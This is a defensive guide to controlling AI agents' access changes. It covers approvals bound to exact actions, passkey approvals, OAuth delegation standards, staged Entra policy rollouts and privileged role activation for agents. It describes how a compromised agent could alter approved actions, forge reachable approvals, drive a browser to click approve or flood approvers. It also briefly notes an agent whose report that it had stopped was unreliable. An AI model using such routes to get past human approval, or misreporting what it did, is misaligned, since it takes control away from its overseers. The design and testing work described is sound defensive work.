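|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agent | A token for one request on Emily's behalf, and a read-only connection | Nothing in the analytics application |
| Policy check and hold | Access workflow | Staff and ownership records, the stored request | The request's status |
| Decision | Approver, through the approval application | A passkey on the approver's own device | Whether the request proceeds |
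| Execution | Provisioning service | The credential that writes permissions | Who can view the dashboard |
| Logging | Logging service | Permission to add entries | Nothing already in the log |

Only the provisioning service can change who sees the dashboard. That makes it the most valuable target for attackers in the design, so its credential should cover only the kinds of grant it has to make. The service reads a record, runs some checks and makes one call, so its code can be short and predictable and doesn't need a language model.

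### Tying an approval to one exact action

Holding a request for approval is of limited use if the approval can later authorise a different action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions in *Approve What, Exactly?* for an approval that protects against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

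In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives a hypothetical example of an approval that meets only the first condition. A procurement employee passes a face scan and approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping address. The employee was present and approved an order, but not the revised one. Tsipursky argues that any material change should void the approval.

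Banks faced this problem earlier. European rules from 2018 for remote payments require *dynamic linking*, which means the code a customer enters must be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. For an access request, the equivalent of the amount and payee is the full set of fields: the action, the target, every parameter, the requester and the agent.

The usual way to link an approval to those fields is a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the request. Kodathala and colleagues write the calculation roughly as:

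*h* = SHA-256(canonical form of the request)

SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a different fingerprint if even one character of its input changes. The *canonical form* is a fixed way of writing the fields. Without it, two programs could list the same fields in a different order and get different fingerprints for the same request. The fingerprint excludes the agent's explanation for the action, so persuasive wording there can't change what the approval covers.

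The approver's device signs a challenge that contains a commitment to *h*. Before acting, the executing service should:

1. compute the digest again from the stored request and compare it with the signed one;
2. verify the signature with the approver's public key;
3. check that the approval has not expired;
4. confirm that nobody has used the approval, and mark it as used in the same indivisible step;
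5. carry out the stored request, ignoring any newer version from the agent.

The fourth step has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the service could check the same approval at the same moment and both find it unused. A *nonce*, a random value that appears in only one request, distinguishes otherwise identical requests, so last month's approval for Emily doesn't cover this month's request.

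Agent software often fails to bind an approval to the exact action approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten *runtimes*, the programs that run agents and pass their calls to tools, and could test eight for this binding. In four of the eight, the action that ran could differ from the one approved. By their reading of the interfaces, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. An organisation should therefore not assume that a runtime's built-in "approve" button prevents the action from changing after approval.

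Kodathala and colleagues also built a gateway that works as described above. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 simulated attacks, it stopped every attempt to swap the approved action, reuse an approval or stretch it to cover more. An approval that was not tied to the action allowed these every time. The approvers in the tests were simulations and language models, but that matters little for this result because the protection comes from comparing digests and doesn't depend on the approver's attention. A program for analysing security protocols also proved, on three stated assumptions, that each approval is tied to its action and can be used only once. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would add confidence.

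One approval can sensibly cover several actions if the approver agrees to the limits. For example, if thirty new employees need to join the same group, their manager could approve a single grant that allows any account on an attached list to be added to that group, can be used at most thirty times and expires on Friday. The service then checks each addition against those terms. The manager has still approved a value or a range for every field, which would not be true of an approval for "onboarding tasks".

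Enforcement prevents actions from running without approval, but a tired approver can still approve a harmful one, so the gateway also needs to limit how many requests an agent can raise. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven runtimes for such a limit, and none imposed one within a run. Their own gateway merges duplicate requests, caps the number waiting and locks out a requester after repeated refusals. Even so, a simulated approver flooded with requests eventually accepted a harmful one in 45% to 60% of trials.

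### When details change or nobody answers

If the agent decides that Emily needs editing rights or a different dashboard, it has to submit a new request and obtain a new approval. Nobody, including the agent, should be able to amend a pending request, because the approver may have the old version open. The safe procedure is to cancel and resubmit. Tsipursky would void an approval only for a *material* change, which is reasonable for a purchase where only the punctuation of the delivery note changes. For access requests, it is simpler to treat every field in the digest as material and exclude cosmetic details, such as the dashboard's display name, from the digest.

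The workflow's reply can also get lost after it saves Emily's request. The agent then has no confirmation that the request exists, so it sends the request again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry from the same authenticated caller returns the original tracking number. Without this rule, the approver would see two requests and might approve both.

A lost reply during execution is harder to handle, because the provisioning service can't determine whether the application acted on the grant. For the dashboard, the service can safely repeat the call under the same request number, because adding Emily to the viewers twice has the same effect as adding her once. But repeating a call that creates a credential might produce a second key that nobody is tracking. The service should therefore check which credentials exist before trying again, and refer the case to a person if the result is unclear.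 A single-use approval guarantees at most one execution, so it may result in none. Somebody then has to ask again, which is acceptable because it avoids an unnoticed duplicate.

If nobody answers in time, the request expires or goes to a backup approver. The backup must have their own authority over the resource, not just be available.

The time limit for answering a request should differ from the time limit for using an approval. Emily has a meeting tomorrow, so her request could wait until the end of the day for an answer. Once given, an approval needs to remain usable for only minutes, because a machine acts on it. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action. If an approved change has to run later, for instance at two in the morning when few people are working, the approver should see and sign the scheduled time, with a short window around it.

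### Proof that the agent cannot produce

An approval in the agent's own chat window is convenient but weak, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can write in the conversation can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers tested agents by attacking them. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. It had followed its procedure, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

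A signed-in browser session is stronger, unless the agent can control the browser. An agent with that control may be able to click the same button as the user, and the approval system would record an ordinary click. Vuppala accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones wants something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that confirms a live person.

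A *passkey* is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with an authenticator, such as the approver's phone or a small hardware device, and the service that checks approvals holds the public key. To ask for an approval, the service sends a challenge. The approver unlocks the phone or touches the device, which signs the challenge with the private key. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but seeing earlier signatures doesn't help an agent make a new one. The key also works only for the service that registered it, so the service will reject a signature made for another site.

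A one-time code, such as one copied from a phone app, gives less protection because it proves that somebody had the code but does not identify the action they meant to approve. If the secret that generates the codes is on a machine the agent can read, the agent can also generate them itself. A passkey stored on the agent's own machine has the same weakness, as does any other proof the agent can reach.

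It's less clear that every approver needs a second device. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, using a phone had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. But confirming on the agent's machine produces no signature for an auditor to verify, and it fails if the agent or an attacker takes over the machine. A company might reasonably use it for group memberships and require a separate device for administrator roles.

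A valid signature does not establish that the signer may approve this request, so the workflow has to check that against its own records. Tsipursky warns against merging the identity check and the approval into a single green tick, because an investigator will later need to know what the person saw and authorised as well as who they were.

A passkey signs a challenge but doesn't display it, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the approver saw the real action. The approver relies on whatever the page or app shows, which can differ from the action that runs. If the agent writes the description, the person is approving the agent's account of the request. The approval application should therefore build its display from the stored fields that the digest covers and label any text from the agent as unverified. The section "What the reviewer needs to see" covers what else the screen should contain.

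### What the three standards provide

Three published standards, all older than the current generation of agents, cover much of this design, but none is a complete approval system.

**OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange** (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a request in which a program trades one token for another that can record who is acting for whom. To act for Emily, the agent sends a token representing her and another representing itself to the *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens. The server can return a token whose subject is Emily and whose `act` field names the agent. This is called *delegation*. The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the application that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Emily. Delegation isn't possible if the agent sends only Emily's token, so an organisation that wants to see its agents in the logs should reject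 such exchanges.

An optional field called `may_act` names a party allowed to act for the subject. When one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields can form a chain that shows the whole history of those handoffs. However, the receiving application may use only the current actor in its access decisions and must treat earlier actors as informational. A company that wants to bar work originating from a particular agent would have to do so when the token is issued.

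The standard contains no approval step and leaves each organisation to decide its own trust model and policy, including which agents may act for which people. Unless the organisation adds a rule, a token remains valid after the agent exchanges it, and the agent can exchange it again. Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which is a good reason for short lifetimes. One example token in the standard lasts a minute. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft rather than an adopted standard, proposes a consistent way to represent an acting agent across different kinds of token, which it says existing specifications lack.

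**Rich Authorization Requests** describe the action. Older OAuth requests use a *scope*, a short label such as "read", which is too vague for a single grant. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replace or supplement it with a structured field called `authorization_details`. For Emily, it might contain:

```
{
  "type": "dashboard_access",
  "actions": ["grant"],
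  "identifier": "dash-4471",
  "privileges": ["viewer"],
  "account": "user-20918"
}
```

The organisation defines the type and may add its own fields, such as `account` here. The authorization server must refuse any request with an unknown type, an unexpected field or a missing required field. It must also make the approved details available to the application, which needs them to enforce the limit.

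In these requests, an object that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so a program that should only read contacts and write photos needs two separate objects. The server may add or change details while the person is deciding, for example by filling in the accounts they select. The executing service should then follow the returned details, since those are what the person approved.

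Lodderstedt and colleagues don't standardise how to compare two requests. Whether "admin" includes "viewer" depends on the application, so software can't decide in general whether a new request exceeds an old approval. Requiring an exact match on every field avoids having to make that judgement. They also let each organisation decide how the details appear on the consent screen, and leave the requesting program to protect them from tampering in transit, for instance by signing the request. Another individual draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), tries to give programs a standard way to discover what a given type should contain, which they currently lack.

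**Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication** (CIBA) lets a program request a user's approval through the user's own device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is designed for situations such as a bank teller needing a customer to confirm something on the customer's phone. The program, called the client, sends an identity provider a request that names the user. The provider immediately returns a request ID and an expiry time (120 seconds in the standard's example) and contacts the user on their device. The client then either polls for the result or waits for the provider to send it. A client that polls while the user is deciding receives `authorization_pending`. The client receives `access_denied` if the user refuses and `expired_token` if the user doesn't respond in time. The request ID stops working after a successful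 response.

CIBA handles the hold, the separate device and the unanswered request, but it doesn't establish that the user is the right approver, because the client names the user and the provider checks only that the user exists. The provider also chooses how to authenticate the user, and the standard does not require a passkey. An optional `binding_message` can appear on both devices to show that the two screens belong to the same transaction, but it is meant to be short, often just a code, and is no substitute for a description of the action. The structured details can be sent in the same request, which Lodderstedt and colleagues explicitly allow.

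The most important decision when using an agent is which program should be the client, because the client receives the resulting tokens. If the agent is the client, a successful approval gives it a new credential, possibly one with the approver's authority. The request number works only once, but the access token may work repeatedly until it expires. It is safer for the access workflow to be the client. The workflow can choose the approver from its own records, treat the response as evidence of the decision, and leave the provisioning service to make the change.

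| Standard | What it contributes | What the organisation must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | A token that names both the person and the agent | Which agents may act for whom; single use; revocation |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A structured description of the exact action | The types and fields; how to display and compare them |
| CIBA | A time-limited request to a person on another device | Who may approve; how they authenticate; which program receives the token |

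Companies have begun to sell combinations of these parts. In a product from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, a policy engine identifies high-risk actions, Auth0 sends a CIBA request with details such as the amount and recipient of a transfer, and the approver taps a physical YubiKey. The tap is good evidence that somebody with the key was present, but whether they knew what they were authorising depends on what the screen showed. IBM goes further and describes the tap as clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action.

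Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two more systems. Hypr's gateway keeps the credentials for company tools, gives agents short-lived tokens for one tool at a time and asks a supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. For coding agents on staff computers, it can route and block traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what the agents do, so a buyer shouldn't rely on it to block their actions there. In Proof's system, a protected key signs evidence of the terms a person approved, and the receiving service can verify it independently. But the agent presents the requested action to the user, so a buyer should ask what ensures that the user sees the same terms that are signed.

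### Testing the enforcement before launch

Vuppala suggests running Emily's request three times with the same valid sign-in. In one run, the approver accepts, and Emily's account should then be able to open the dashboard. In another, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and her permissions should not change. The third run simulates a lost reply after the workflow has saved the request, and a retry should leave only one request, with its original tracking number.

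Tsipursky's proposal adds a useful fourth test, which is to change a material term after the person has approved and see whether the system voids the approval. A team could also let an approval expire before the provisioning service picks it up, and leave a request unanswered overnight. The tester should compare the application's permissions before and after each run, because an agent's report that it stopped is the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in Lemkin's case.

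## Switching on access policy changes in stages

The checks on Emily's request ensure that the approved change is the one that runs. A policy for the whole workforce can pass all of them and still do harm. Suppose an administrator approves a rule that every employee must sign in with *multifactor authentication* (MFA), which adds a second proof of identity such as a phone prompt. Some warehouse staff don't carry phones on the night shift, so they can't sign in once the rule takes effect. The rule is worded as the administrator intended, and nobody could have found this problem by reading it.

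An organisation should therefore treat whether to approve a policy and when to enforce it as separate decisions. The security team can approve a policy by reading it, because the question is whether the organisation wants the rule. When to enforce it depends on whether staff can comply yet. To find that out, the organisation needs records of real sign-ins and help from people who know the staff, such as the support desk.

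### What Microsoft's agent may do alone

The Conditional Access Optimization Agent in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, is a well-documented example. *Conditional Access* is the part of Entra that checks each sign-in against the organisation's policies, then allows it, blocks it or asks for something more, such as MFA or a company-managed device. The agent looks for people and applications that these policies miss and drafts new policies to cover them. It can also plan the stages in which a new policy takes effect, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* explains.

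The agent drafts new policies in *report-only mode*, in which Entra evaluates a policy at each sign-in and logs the result but doesn't enforce it. Microsoft introduced this mode because customers struggled to work out how many people a policy would affect. Phased rollout came later, for a similar reason. Rahul Prakash (2025) explains in *What's New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?* that a mistake in these policies can lock out users and flood the support desk.

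Microsoft's current documentation divides the work like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What an administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Find a gap | Scans every 24 hours | Nothing |
| Draft a new policy | Creates it in report-only mode | Nothing, unless a setting requires approval first |
| Change an existing policy | Suggests the change | Approves it |
| Plan a rollout | Assigns groups to five phases | Reviews, edits and accepts the plan |
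| Widen the rollout | Recommends waiting, advancing or rolling back | Selects the next phase |
| Respond to many blocked sign-ins | Pauses the rollout and returns the policy to report-only mode | Finds the cause and decides whether to restart |

Microsoft lets Security Readers and Global Readers see the agent's suggestions but not act on them. Conditional Access Administrators, Security Administrators and Global Administrators can act on them. Only a Security Administrator can set the agent up. The rollout instructions also list Security Administrator as the minimum role, so a company that wants Conditional Access Administrators to run rollouts should test whether their role is enough.

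Some suggestions draw on alerts from Microsoft's Defender security software. According to *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Security Administrators can open those alerts, but an administrator without permission to view this evidence can still accept the suggestion.

Microsoft has reduced what happens automatically after an administrator accepts a plan. In December 2025, administrators could let the agent advance through the phases on a schedule. By March 2026, Microsoft described only rollouts that an administrator advances. Some of its settings documentation still mentions a fixed number of days between phases, which seems to belong to the earlier scheduled method. Administrators should therefore check how their own system behaves.

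The current arrangement is sensible because pausing by mistake usually does less harm than advancing by mistake. But a pause removes protection from everyone in the earlier phases. An attacker with several employees' passwords might be able to trigger a pause by repeatedly failing the new check, so staff should look at who was blocked before blaming the policy.

One administrator can take a policy through the whole procedure. A company that wants two approvers for a policy covering all staff has to add the second one itself, for example through change tickets. In a preview integration with the ticketing system ServiceNow, the agent opens a change request for each suggestion. Microsoft says the agent can implement the change automatically once somebody approves the request. Approval and activation then become one step again, so whoever approves the ticket needs to know that the change may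 take effect immediately.

### From a gap to the first group

In a company with 12,000 staff and no policy requiring MFA for all of them, the agent's daily scan would cover only users and applications that appeared in the previous 24 hours, up to 300 users and 150 applications per run. A separate analysis checks every enabled policy to find users with no MFA requirement. If it finds more than 100, it shows a sample and the total, so an administrator shouldn't mistake the sample for the full list.

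The agent drafts a policy that requires MFA from everyone, and Entra starts logging what the policy would have done. Microsoft defines four report-only results:

- **Success:** the sign-in already met the requirement, for example because the person had completed MFA earlier.
- **Failure:** the sign-in did not meet a requirement that Entra can check without asking the person, such as the state of their device. A policy that blocks access outright also produces this result.
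- **User action required:** Entra would have asked the person to do something, such as complete MFA.
- **Not applied:** the policy's conditions did not match, or the policy excludes the person.

An administrator who searches the log for "failure" might find none of the people whom the MFA policy would lock out. Suppose 9,000 staff already use MFA and show "success", while the other 3,000 show "user action required". Most of the 3,000 would answer the prompt and carry on working, but 240 have no working second factor and appear in the log with the same result. The company can find many of the 240 by comparing the 3,000 names with its records of who has registered a second factor, although this would miss anyone who registered a phone they no longer own.

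Microsoft's *Conditional Access insights and reporting* describes a dashboard that lets an administrator filter sign-ins by result and look up one person. Anyone who downloads the sign-in logs instead needs the JSON format to get the report-only results.

Before enforcing a new policy, the company must exclude its *emergency accounts*, often called break-glass accounts. These are administrator accounts kept for when nobody else can sign in. If the policy covers them too, one error can lock out everyone able to correct it. Microsoft's *Review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* recommends the exclusion, and the agent looks for existing policies that lack it.

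An administrator can ask for the exclusion in the agent's custom instructions, but these are a prompt, and the model may not follow them. A better safeguard, now in preview, is *policy plans*, which Microsoft announced in November 2026. A plan groups related rules under shared conditions, and if it excludes the emergency accounts, no individual rule can include them again. With either method, an administrator should check the finished policy and sign in with an emergency account before the first phase. Because the exclusion leaves a powerful account outside the new protection, that account needs its own strong credential and an alert whenever anyone uses it.

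When the administrator starts the rollout, the agent copies the policy and applies the copy only to the groups in the first phase. The original stays in report-only mode for all staff, so the company keeps collecting data on people the rollout hasn't reached. Microsoft's instructions are inconsistent about whether the copy is enforced immediately or starts in report-only mode. An administrator should check which mode the copy is in, because a first day without complaints is uninformative if the policy wasn't being enforced.

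The administrator can then move to the next phase, return to the previous one or mark the rollout as complete. Marking it complete skips any remaining stages and applies the policy to all the remaining groups at once. The company should compare the groups in the plan with its full staff list, since the enforced copy may never apply to an employee who isn't in any of them.

All this applies to new policies. An administrator who accepts a suggested change to an existing policy changes the live policy directly, and that policy may already govern thousands of people. Microsoft advises first making a report-only copy with the proposed change and comparing its results with those of the live policy.

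### What report-only data cannot reveal

Report-only mode records how Entra would have evaluated actual sign-ins, but it can't show what people would have done next. Someone who faces a prompt might complete it, give up, call the support desk or borrow a colleague's account.

Microsoft's policy impact view goes back one month at most, so it may also miss people who haven't signed in recently, such as an employee on parental leave or an accountant who opens one system each quarter. The view covers only interactive sign-ins, in which a person takes part. A script that signs in overnight under an employee's account could therefore fail on the first night of enforcement without ever having appeared in the view, so administrators need to check the full logs for automated jobs.

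Report-only mode does not cover policies that apply to "user actions", such as registering a new sign-in method. The change log *Conditional Access* describes a registration problem at companies that require a phishing-resistant sign-in method for all resources while they are still introducing passkeys. An employee who tries to add a passkey to Microsoft's Authenticator app can get stuck in a loop, apparently because the policy demands the kind of credential the employee is trying to set up. An administrator who watched only existing users sign in would probably miss this, so somebody should test the policy with a new account and a new phone.

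A "failure" result doesn't show whether the block would have been a mistake. Either a travelling salesperson or an attacker with her password could cause ten failures from an unfamiliar country, so someone has to find out which it was before counting them as harm.

The platform can also change between testing and enforcement, so old results need to be checked again before a policy is enforced. Help Net Security's *Conditional Access enforcement change coming to Microsoft Entra* (2026) reported that Microsoft would change how it enforces policies that cover all resources but exclude some. These policies would begin to apply when an application asks only for basic information about the user, a kind of sign-in to which they had not previously applied. The planned start was 27 March 2026, though the change log later gave 15 June as the start of what appears to be the same rollout. A company that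 collected report-only data in February and enforced its policy in July could have seen prompts that its data did not predict.

Staff may also notice report-only mode. A policy in this mode that requires a compliant device can repeatedly ask people on macOS, iOS and Android to select a certificate, even though it blocks nobody. Microsoft suggests excluding those platforms from such policies, but then the company gets no report-only data on them.

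### A rollout to 12,000 people

Suppose the MFA policy would wrongly lock out 2% of the 12,000 staff. If the company enforces it for everyone at once, 240 people lose access on the same morning. The table shows what happens if it uses four phases instead. (Microsoft's agent plans five, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

| Phase | Users added | Locked out in this phase | Total locked out so far | Lockouts avoided by stopping here |
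|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 6 | 6 | 234 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 24 | 30 | 210 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 4 | 7,500 | 150 | 240 | 0 |

If nobody intervenes, the phases lock out the same 240 people, only more slowly. That makes life easier for the support desk, but the large saving comes from stopping. The company should write its stopping rule before the first phase, because people who have announced a schedule will be tempted to explain away the first complaints. A reasonable rule would be:

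1. Wait at least two working days after each phase begins.
2. Return the policy to report-only mode if it wrongly locks out 1% or more of the people just added. This means three people in phase 1 and 12 in phase 2.
3. Return it immediately, whatever the percentage, if it locks out an emergency account or somebody whose work can't wait, such as a hospital pharmacist on duty.
4. Restart only after fixing the cause, and begin with the phase that failed.

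If the true lockout rate is 2%, the company should expect six cases in phase 1, twice the limit. If the affected people are spread randomly through the workforce, there is a 94% chance that phase 1 will produce at least three cases and stop the rollout. If it doesn't, phase 2 would almost certainly do so. On average, seven or eight people would lose access instead of 240.

This assumes that the company hears about every lockout. If only half of the people locked out report it, the chance of stopping in phase 1 falls to 58%. Because phase 1 includes only 300 people, the support desk can contact everyone who has not signed in successfully since the phase began.

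This rule is still needed alongside Microsoft's automatic pause, which takes effect only when the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in a phase, far above 2%. The pause counts sign-ins rather than people, so repeated blocked attempts by one person raise the percentage. But if the 294 unaffected people in phase 1 each signed in five times a day, the other six would each have to be blocked 28 times that day to trigger the pause. The pause protects against a badly broken policy, but it could also stop a good one, since a policy designed to block an outdated sign-in method may correctly block more than 10% of attempts.

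The example's weakest assumption is that lockouts are spread evenly. If all 240 affected people work in the warehouses and the plan leaves the warehouses until last, the first three phases will lock nobody out and the fourth will lock out all 240. This could happen because the agent starts with groups where it expects little disruption and takes into account how well each group coped with earlier policies. Microsoft also wants the early groups to be representative, but people who rarely have trouble signing in don't represent those who do. The administrator can edit the plan, and should include a few people from every site, job and type of device in phase 1.

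Even if the first phase locks out no one in a random sample of 300 people, the true lockout rate could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 120 people across the company, so later phases need the same rule.

Stopping the rollout restores access only if someone can still reach the controls. An administrator in an early phase might be locked out, so the person on duty should have a tested emergency account ready before each new phase begins. They also need to know whether to stop the rollout or return to the previous phase. Returning to the previous phase cancels the current one but leaves the policy in force for earlier groups, so it is the right choice only if the problem is confined to the new group.

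The fix may change what was approved. If an administrator edits the policy's *grant controls*, meaning what a person must do to get access, Microsoft's agent cancels the rollout. This restriction is useful because the approval and the test data both relate to the old requirement. Administrators can still change the groups in phases that haven't started, so the company should record who moved people between phases and why.

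### The cost of waiting

While a policy is in report-only mode, the gap it was meant to close stays open. Microsoft's agent doesn't count report-only policies as coverage when it looks for people without MFA. Secureframe, a compliance company, also doesn't count them. It creates policies in report-only mode for customers who handle sensitive US government information, so that nobody loses access at setup. Its compliance tests then fail until the customer switches the policies on.

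The cost of the delay is possible to estimate. Suppose the company spends two weeks in report-only mode and one week on each of the first three phases. Adding up the people still unprotected each week gives

24,000 + 11,700 + 10,500 + 7,500 = 53,700 user-weeks,

or a little over 1,000 user-years. If attackers would take over 0.5% of unprotected accounts a year, and MFA would have stopped them, the delay leads to about five stolen accounts. Both the rate and MFA's perfect record are assumptions made for the example.

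In return, the phases and the stopping rule avoid about 233 lockouts. The slow schedule is therefore worthwhile only if a stolen account costs less than about 45 times as much as a lockout. If each lockout costs $200 in lost work and support time, the break-even point is around $9,000 per stolen account, and a serious account takeover could easily cost more.

This supports a faster rollout more than it supports skipping the stages. With three days in report-only mode and two days on each of the first three phases, the expected number of stolen accounts falls to about 1.3, and break-even rises to roughly 180 times the cost of a lockout. The company would have less data on people who seldom sign in, so it would rely more on its support desk. Time spent fixing a fault would add to the exposure under either schedule.

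The order of the phases also affects security. Administrators' accounts are among the most valuable to an attacker, and a plan that leaves high-impact groups until last may leave them exposed the longest. The company could protect administrators first with a separate, smaller policy. Microsoft (2026) describes an Identity Risk Reduction Agent, in preview, that can check whether privileged users are ready for phishing-resistant sign-in and recommend a policy for them. Administrators approve its recommendations before the system makes any change, and the new policy then starts in report-only mode with emergency accounts excluded.

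During an active attack, even two days may be too long to wait. If attackers are using a sign-in method that no employee has used in the past month, the company could block that method immediately and stage the broader policy afterwards. The immediate block should lock out few people.

Many delays happen only because somebody forgets the policy. An administrator can hide one of the agent's suggestions for 14 days at a time, and a report-only policy causes few complaints to remind anyone it exists. Every report-only policy should have an owner and a date by which that person must enforce it, change it or delete it. Microsoft creates some policies in customers' systems itself and later enforces them after giving notice. This closes gaps that customers neglect, but a customer who misses the notice gets an enforced policy that nobody there has tested.

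### Preview and apply in infrastructure management

Engineers who manage servers and networks have long separated proposing a change from making it. With Terraform, a widely used tool, they write files describing the systems they want. The `plan` command lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, and `apply` makes the changes. An engineer can save a plan for a colleague to review and then apply that exact plan. Terraform rejects the saved plan if its record of the systems has changed since the plan was made.

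Entra's closest equivalents to a Terraform plan are a view that highlights the proposed edits to a policy and the What If tool. Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes the tool as showing which policies would apply to a particular identity, resource and set of conditions. Like the plan, both are good at catching configuration mistakes, such as a missing exclusion for the emergency accounts. But a preview of the MFA policy would list one new rule for 12,000 people without showing that 240 of them have no second factor. A company therefore also needs the early phases to find out whether its staff can follow the rule.

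## Granting, activating and reviewing access

A staged rollout limits how many people a faulty policy can reach, but it does not limit the access an agent already holds. Suppose the company with 12,000 staff sets up an agent to repair email problems, such as a shared mailbox that still forwards invoices to someone who has left. The agent reads mail settings every day but needs to change them only about six times a month. The company has to decide what access the agent keeps between repairs and who may activate the rest.

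### Registering the agent and naming its owner

A security team should be able to list its agents and state who owns each one, what it is for, which systems it can reach and when to retire it. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) treats any agent as ungoverned if the team can't give these details. The entry for the mail agent might read: "This agent repairs mailbox settings when staff report a fault. The head of messaging owns it. It can read settings at any time but can change them only during an approved hour. It must be renewed or retired by 30 June."

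In Microsoft Entra, each agent can have its own identity, which developers create from a reusable template called a *blueprint*. Whoever creates a blueprint automatically becomes its owner, and owners can manage their agents without an administrator role. A separate person, the *sponsor*, is accountable for decisions about the agent's access and how long it exists. Separating the roles is useful because the developer who built the agent is rarely the best judge of whether the company still needs it.

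However, Microsoft allows companies to add the sponsor after creating the agent, so an agent can start work with nobody accountable for it. *Troubleshooting*, a practitioner's playbook for Entra's agent identities, lists agents with no sponsor, and agents whose listed sponsor left the firm three weeks earlier, among the faults that a support team should expect. In another entry, the system disables agents overnight because their sponsor has left, which breaks production. A company can avoid both problems by transferring agents as part of its leaving procedure, with the sponsor's manager as the default successor.

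Sponsors can disable an agent or recoverably delete it, but they can't re-enable or restore it, according to Entradiff's *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This works well for sponsors, who may not be technical. If a sponsor disables or deletes an agent needlessly, the result is an interruption, and someone else has to agree before the agent regains its access.

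The people who manage agents also need limits. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for managing agents. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw, since patched, that let holders of the role take over program identities unrelated to agents. A company that had assigned the role freely, assuming it affected only agents, had given those people much more access than it intended.

### What an agent may hold

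Microsoft denies agents some permissions even if an administrator consents. An agent identity cannot be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft also blocks agents from several permissions in Graph, the interface through which programs read and change Entra data. The blocked permissions include those for rewriting every user account and managing every application. In these cases, the platform itself enforces the "never permit" outcome.

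Microsoft describes the roles still open to agents as lower-privileged ones, "such as a reader role", but its list of more than 80 includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, whose holders run a company's entire email and file-sharing systems. It also includes Customer LockBox Access Approver, whose holders decide whether Microsoft's engineers may see a customer's data during a support case. A company that wants a person to make that decision has to avoid assigning the role to agents itself.

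An administrator can also grant a permission once, on the blueprint, and every agent created from it inherits that permission. This avoids repeated consent prompts, but an administrator who approves a permission for three agents may also be approving it for forty that developers create next year. Administrators should therefore reserve blueprint grants for access that would be harmless in any number of agents, and grant anything stronger to agents individually.

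A role with read-only access to settings covers the mail agent's daily work. Exchange Administrator would cover the repairs, but the narrower Exchange Recipient Administrator might be enough and can also be assigned to agents. The company should try the narrower role first.

### Eligible and active roles

A *standing privilege* is a permission that is always usable, whether or not its holder needs it. *Just-in-time access* replaces it with a permission that somebody switches on for a particular task or period. Entra provides this through its Privileged Identity Management (PIM) service.

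PIM separates *eligible* roles from *active* ones. A person with an active role can use it immediately. A person with an eligible role must activate it first, and then has exactly the same powers until the activation ends. Either kind of assignment can have an end date:

| Assignment | When the holder can use the role |
|---|---|
| Permanent active | At any time |
| Time-bound active | At any time between two dates |
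| Permanent eligible | After activating it, with no end date on the right to do so |
| Time-bound eligible | After activating it, between two dates |

To activate a role, an employee enters a reason and chooses how long they need it, up to a maximum set by administrators. The company can also require MFA and consent from a designated approver. For roles that cover Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the employee can also narrow the scope during activation. In Microsoft's example, someone eligible for a role across a whole subscription activates it for selected resource groups within that subscription.

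Approval is optional. If the company hasn't turned it on for a role, an eligible employee can start using the role after completing the other activation steps. Activation then leaves a record and makes a stolen password less useful, but no one has to approve it. Where approval is on, Microsoft lets approvers accept requests in bulk, which saves a manager time but undermines the purpose of having a manager review them.

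An assignment with an end date can also remain in place after the access is no longer needed. Its holder can request an extension shortly before the end date or a renewal afterwards, and a Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator decides. Microsoft presents this as a convenience, since administrators can wait for the requests to arrive. But the request comes from someone who wants to keep the access, and the administrator may know little about the work. Asking when the holder last used the role, and for what, would help the administrator judge whether it is still needed.

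### Separating the requester from the approver

Microsoft has described how its IT department handled privileged roles when the identity service was still called Azure AD. An employee requested the role, and both their manager and the owner of the service had to agree. The manager was likely to know whether the job required the role, and the service owner was better placed to know what damage the role could do. An administrator then made the employee eligible, and the employee could activate the role.

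An agent complicates this division because one person may hold several of the positions. The developer who builds the mail agent owns its blueprint, may also be its sponsor, and is probably the person requesting its Exchange role. If the developer can also approve the request, one person may hold all four positions, with no independent check. A workable minimum is two people: the sponsor, who confirms that the agent needs the role, and the owner of the email system, who decides whether to allow it.

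The same rule should apply at activation, so the person who asks for a repair shouldn't also approve activating the role for it. If the agent was made eligible in January because it may sometimes need the role, someone else still has to check that a particular repair in March is genuine.

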